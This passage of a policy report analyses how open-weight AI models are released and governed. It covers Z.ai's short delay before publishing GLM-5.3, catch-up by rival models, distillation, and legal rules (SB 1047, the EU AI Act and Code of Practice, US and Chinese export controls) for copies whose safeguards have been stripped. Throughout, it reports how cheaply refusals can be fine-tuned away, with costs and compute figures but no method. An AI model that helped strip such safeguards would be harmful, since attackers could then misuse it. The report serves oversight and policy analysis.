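Z.ai's two-week delay was far too short for this purpose. Its partners could have found flaws and perhaps fixed the most urgent ones, but users would have had hardly any time to install the fixes. If defenders had a real head start on GLM-5.3, most of it came from the four months when they could already use Mythos Preview. Even the longest lag in the earlier table would be short for biology, where defences can take years to prepare.

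### Whether a rival publishes first

A developer loses its reason for holding back a model when someone else publishes an equally capable one. The further ahead the developer is, the lower this risk. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored far higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

With a lead that large over other open-weight models, Z.ai could have waited longer than 11 days and still denied attackers capabilities they couldn't get from another open-weight model. It is hard to tell how much longer. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only ten weeks, by fine-tuning alone, so a competitor with a similar base model might have caught up within a few months, which is still many times longer than the delay Z.ai chose.

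Anthropic had a closed rival from the start in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI ranks the jump that GPT-5.5 made in April 2026 alongside Mythos Preview's. Epoch AI argues that the two models were less similar than they first appeared, because both scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. By June, according to Axios, OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

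A closed rival does not end a head start in the way an open one does, as long as its developer also controls access. OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable models for exploiting flaws, whereas GLM-5.3 had no such restriction once its weights were out. Saturated benchmarks also make it harder to judge whether a rival has caught up. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, while Anthropic had reported 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview in April. On ExploitBench, which is less saturated, Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, far above GLM-5.3. In another test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April, but not with its successor, Mythos 5.

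The US restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that controlling one developer and not its rivals can leave partial substitutes available. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the same month, and it could replace the American models for some purposes. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it matched leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, as Axios reported. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at building exploits. The restriction therefore kept a useful ability from foreign attackers for a while, but also from foreign defenders. It also made GLM-5.2's lag harder to measure, because outside researchers who wanted to check Z.ai's claims of parity sometimes had no access to Mythos, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

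Hosted stages may help a rival catch up. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which means training it on their answers. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is right, every month of general hosted access gives competitors more answers to train on. Restricting a model to vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes distillation harder.

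### Whether the developer can still refuse

A trial can prevent harm only if its results can change the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model has a 10 percent chance of causing $500 million of damage, and that a trial would detect a harmful model 60 percent of the time. If the developer always stops the release after a warning, the trial prevents an expected $30 million of damage. If commercial pressure leads it to stop after only one warning in ten, the figure falls to $3 million. Keeping the safeguards on during the trial also reduces the benefit, because it makes detection less likely. If the detection rate dropped to 20 percent, a developer that always stopped after a warning would prevent only $10 million of expected damage. False alarms would reduce the benefit further, since they would keep harmless models from people who could use them.

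On August 14, before the trial had begun, Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing its security assessments. Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days ahead of its deadline, according to noze. Neither Axios nor Baptista and Chen mention any test result that would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights.

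The trial may still have been genuine. Z.ai may have had private limits that GLM-5.3 did not reach, and setting a date helped defenders plan. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds before. He took the delay as a sign that risk management was becoming more sophisticated. Still, a company that has promised weights to its customers will find it hard to withdraw the promise, and will tend to read ambiguous results as reassuring.

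Anthropic avoided this pressure by never offering the weights of Mythos Preview. Its staged release ends in hosted access, so it could tighten the limits or suspend the model if problems emerged. Thinking Machines took a middle course with Inkling-Small. According to Axios, the company said in advance that it would release the weights once testing was complete. This committed it to releasing the weights but let it take as long as the tests required.

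*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to report embarrassing results, and a board would remove that worry. The developer would still make the final decision about release. A developer that wanted to keep that decision open during testing could publish beforehand the results that would make it withhold the weights, such as a copy with its safeguards removed completing a set share of simulated attacks. It would then announce a release date only after outside testers had reported.

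## How laws and company policies treat removable safeguards

When someone misuses a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, the developer that published the weights, the person who removed the safeguards and the site that hosts the copy could be held responsible, as well as the misuser. Lawmakers have concentrated on the developer and have tried to define how much the model must be changed before it becomes someone else's responsibility.

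### Who answers for a stripped copy

The case for holding the developer responsible is that it can foresee the harm and is the only party that can act before any copies exist. A developer that publishes weights in 2026 knows that somebody will probably remove the refusals within days, for a few thousand dollars at most. Before release, it can filter the training text, test a version with the refusals removed or withhold the weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

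The person who removed the safeguards is more directly to blame, but is often anonymous and rarely able to pay damages. In a hypothetical case, a copy without safeguards contributes to $50 million of fraud, and the hobbyist who uploaded it owns $20,000. The victims could recover at most 0.04 percent of their losses from the hobbyist, and the threat of a judgment above $20,000 would add no deterrence.

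Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) gives the case against holding developers liable for whatever people generate with their models or modified versions of them. On paper, such a law applies equally to open and closed models. In practice, it burdens open developers more, because their users can alter the model to produce illegal content and the developers cannot stop them. Open developers could protect themselves only by keeping the weights private, even if publishing them would do more good than harm. Stanford HAI suggests that some rules would work better if they applied downstream of the developer.

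This objection is strong against a law that makes the developer pay for every harm. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, which a developer could meet by testing a copy of the model with its safeguards removed and acting on the results.

Hosts differ in how much they can do. A commercial service that sells access to models with their safeguards removed runs them itself, takes payment and could screen requests, so the case for holding it responsible is strong. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise identifies the firms that provide access to models as often the best placed to act. A public repository such as Hugging Face cannot test every uploaded model, but it could act on the many copies whose names advertise that they are "uncensored".

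### California's $10 million line

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have set a dollar threshold above which responsibility passed from the developer to the modifier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but its text is still the most detailed American attempt at such a rule.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its "derivatives" from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not release a model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down, but this requirement applied only to copies they controlled, so publishing weights was not in itself a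 violation.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer was meant to remain responsible. An earlier version of the bill had no such threshold in its definition of a dangerous model. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that definition counted hazardous capabilities even if they appeared only after fine-tuning.

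The bill's final text has an apparent drafting error. It defines one kind of derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out every cheaper fine-tune, including a copy whose safeguards were removed for $4,400, so neither the developer nor the modifier would be responsible for it. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards.

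The bill also applied a form of marginal risk test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

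The bill would probably not have applied to GLM-5.3. That model descends from GLM-5, whose main training, by the earlier estimate, took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations and cost $9.5 million. Those figures are about a fifteenth of the bill's compute threshold and a tenth of its cost threshold.

### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that puts it on the EU market. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider, and the repository is not. This also applies to developers outside the EU.

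Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

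The table converts these rules into dollars, using the processor speed and price assumed earlier for GLM-5.3, and compares the amounts with the $4,400 Anthropic spent removing that model's refusals.

| Rule | Computation at which the modifier takes over | Approximate cost | Multiple of $4,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | $42 million | 9,500 |
| EU, using the estimate for GLM-5's training | A third of 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations | $3.2 million | 720 |
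| EU, original unknown, systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵ operations | $4.6 million | 1,050 |
| EU, original unknown, other models | A third of 10²³ operations | $46,000 | 11 |

At these prices, SB 1047's limit on operations matters more than its $10 million limit, because 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about four times that much. Whichever rule applies, a person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result while staying far below the limit. Malicious fine-tuning might exceed the European limit, because a third of the computation used for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $1.4 million, which is within the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker, but such an attacker would be unlikely to register as a provider.

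The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. But removing safeguards should take a smaller share of training computation as models grow, so people who remove them from the most capable models would be the furthest below the threshold.

Another reason the guidelines give for the threshold is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that smaller modifications are more foreseeable, and that removing refusals is the most foreseeable of all. The original developer therefore has to plan for it, while the person who does it usually has no duties as a provider. Hobbyists may also fall outside the rules because the rules apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

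To cover the removal of GLM-5.3's refusals, the Commission would have to lower the threshold from a third to about 0.05 percent of the original training compute. That would also cover a clinic that used the same amount of compute to adapt the model to its patients' language. A rule aimed at copies with their safeguards removed would instead have to depend on how a modification changed the model's behaviour and whether the modifier intended that change, because ordinary fine-tuning can remove refusals by accident.

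Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new EU ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose or placed on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Regulators will have to decide whether a refusal that users can easily remove counts as a reasonable measure.

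### What the EU asks of developers who publish weights

The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimate, GLM-5's main training took about two-thirds of that, and the later training that produced GLM-5.3 could have pushed the total past that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. Developers cannot avoid the classification by citing a model's safeguards, because the guidelines treat safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

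The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how providers of such models can meet their duties. It is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it has to show that it complies in some other way. Several of its measures bear directly on removable safeguards:

- Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model.
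- Developers must test at least as skilfully as the misusers they are worried about.
- Evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Developers must report the risk with safeguards in place alongside results from the model at its full ability.

The robustness requirement is hard to meet with refusals alone when removing them costs a few thousand dollars. A developer could meet it by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text, or by showing that the model would be acceptably safe without refusals. The Code also mentions withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard. If the risk is unacceptable, a developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but for open weights only a restriction before publication would have much effect.

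The Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with the number of users, the release strategy and the offence-defence balance. It doesn't set a minimum cost for removal. It also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Z.ai gave partners GLM-5.3 only 11 days before publishing it, although the company could have started its own tests earlier.

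A developer does not have to follow the Code's rules on securing a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because few people would steal a model worse than a free one. Each release of a more capable open model also extends the exemption to more closed models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission could impose fines from August 2, 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 three weeks after that date. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

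### Whether company frameworks require tests without safeguards

Companies that sign the Code commit to putting its testing requirements into their own safety frameworks. For models with systemic risk, these requirements include giving evaluators the least safeguarded version where appropriate. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, all of which have released open-weight models. It does not include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. Most of the companies behind the most capable open-weight models of 2026 have therefore not signed the clearest written commitment to such tests, though the AI Act still applies to models they place on the EU market.

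Outside the Code, companies have taken different approaches. Before release, OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested copies of their models with the safeguards removed. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral, which has since signed the Code, had published only a framework for moderating what users type into its models, which does not protect downloaded copies.

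A written requirement would also need to define "without safeguards". A company could test a copy trained only to comply, as Thinking Machines did, or one also trained to be better at the dangerous task, as OpenAI did. The Code requires developers to match the skills of likely misusers, which suggests the second test whenever those misusers could afford the extra training.

### The American debate

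In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. It proposed collecting evidence on their risks and acting if the evidence warranted it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for this advice.

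The Biden administration's last major export rule, published the same month, required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

By July 2026 American officials were concentrating on Chinese developers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that White House and Treasury officials accused Moonshot AI of training on the answers of American models and threatened sanctions. Uren opposes an outright ban because American companies benefit from Chinese models, as Hugging Face did. Lawfare mentions the possibility of holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned against broad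 restrictions.

Making hosts liable based on a model's country of origin would do little about copies whose safeguards have been removed. A host could be liable for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with its safeguards intact, but not for an American model with its safeguards removed. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues instead for subjecting Chinese models to the same mandatory safety testing as any others.

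The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on November 20. The chairs call American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. These measures would protect organisations from flaws or hidden influence in the models they use. They would not stop a criminal from downloading a copy with its safeguards removed, and people can remove the safeguards from American open-weight models too.

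Other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous release. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). For an open-weight model, the government would have to make that case before publication, when the only evidence would be test results, many of them from the developer. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

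Any American licensing system would also face the constitutional question of whether model weights are a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into such a system either way.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to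 prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are already public, so the draft would not affect them. It could affect their successors, because a licence requirement would let officials stop a release before it became permanent. How much this would reduce misuse depends on how officials assess applications. They could require test results from a copy with its safeguards removed, or they could approve releases mainly on commercial and strategic grounds. Until the final list takes effect, developers must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

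In July, Uren suggested that the Chinese government would soon become uncomfortable with companies publishing powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. China's leading developers have published most of the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese licensing could slow the spread of new capabilities more than an American rule that applied only to American developers.

### What export controls can still reach

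Export controls cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Just Security adds that controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

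Even for models whose weights are still private, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government lifted its June 2026 order after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely.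 Such a delay would give defenders more time to prepare for the next open-weight model.

Chip controls do far less to stop people from removing safeguards from models that are already public, because removal takes little computing power. Anthropic spent 2,200 processor-hours on GLM-5.3, or about a day and a half on 64 processors. A practiced team would need the same 64 processors for less than ten hours.
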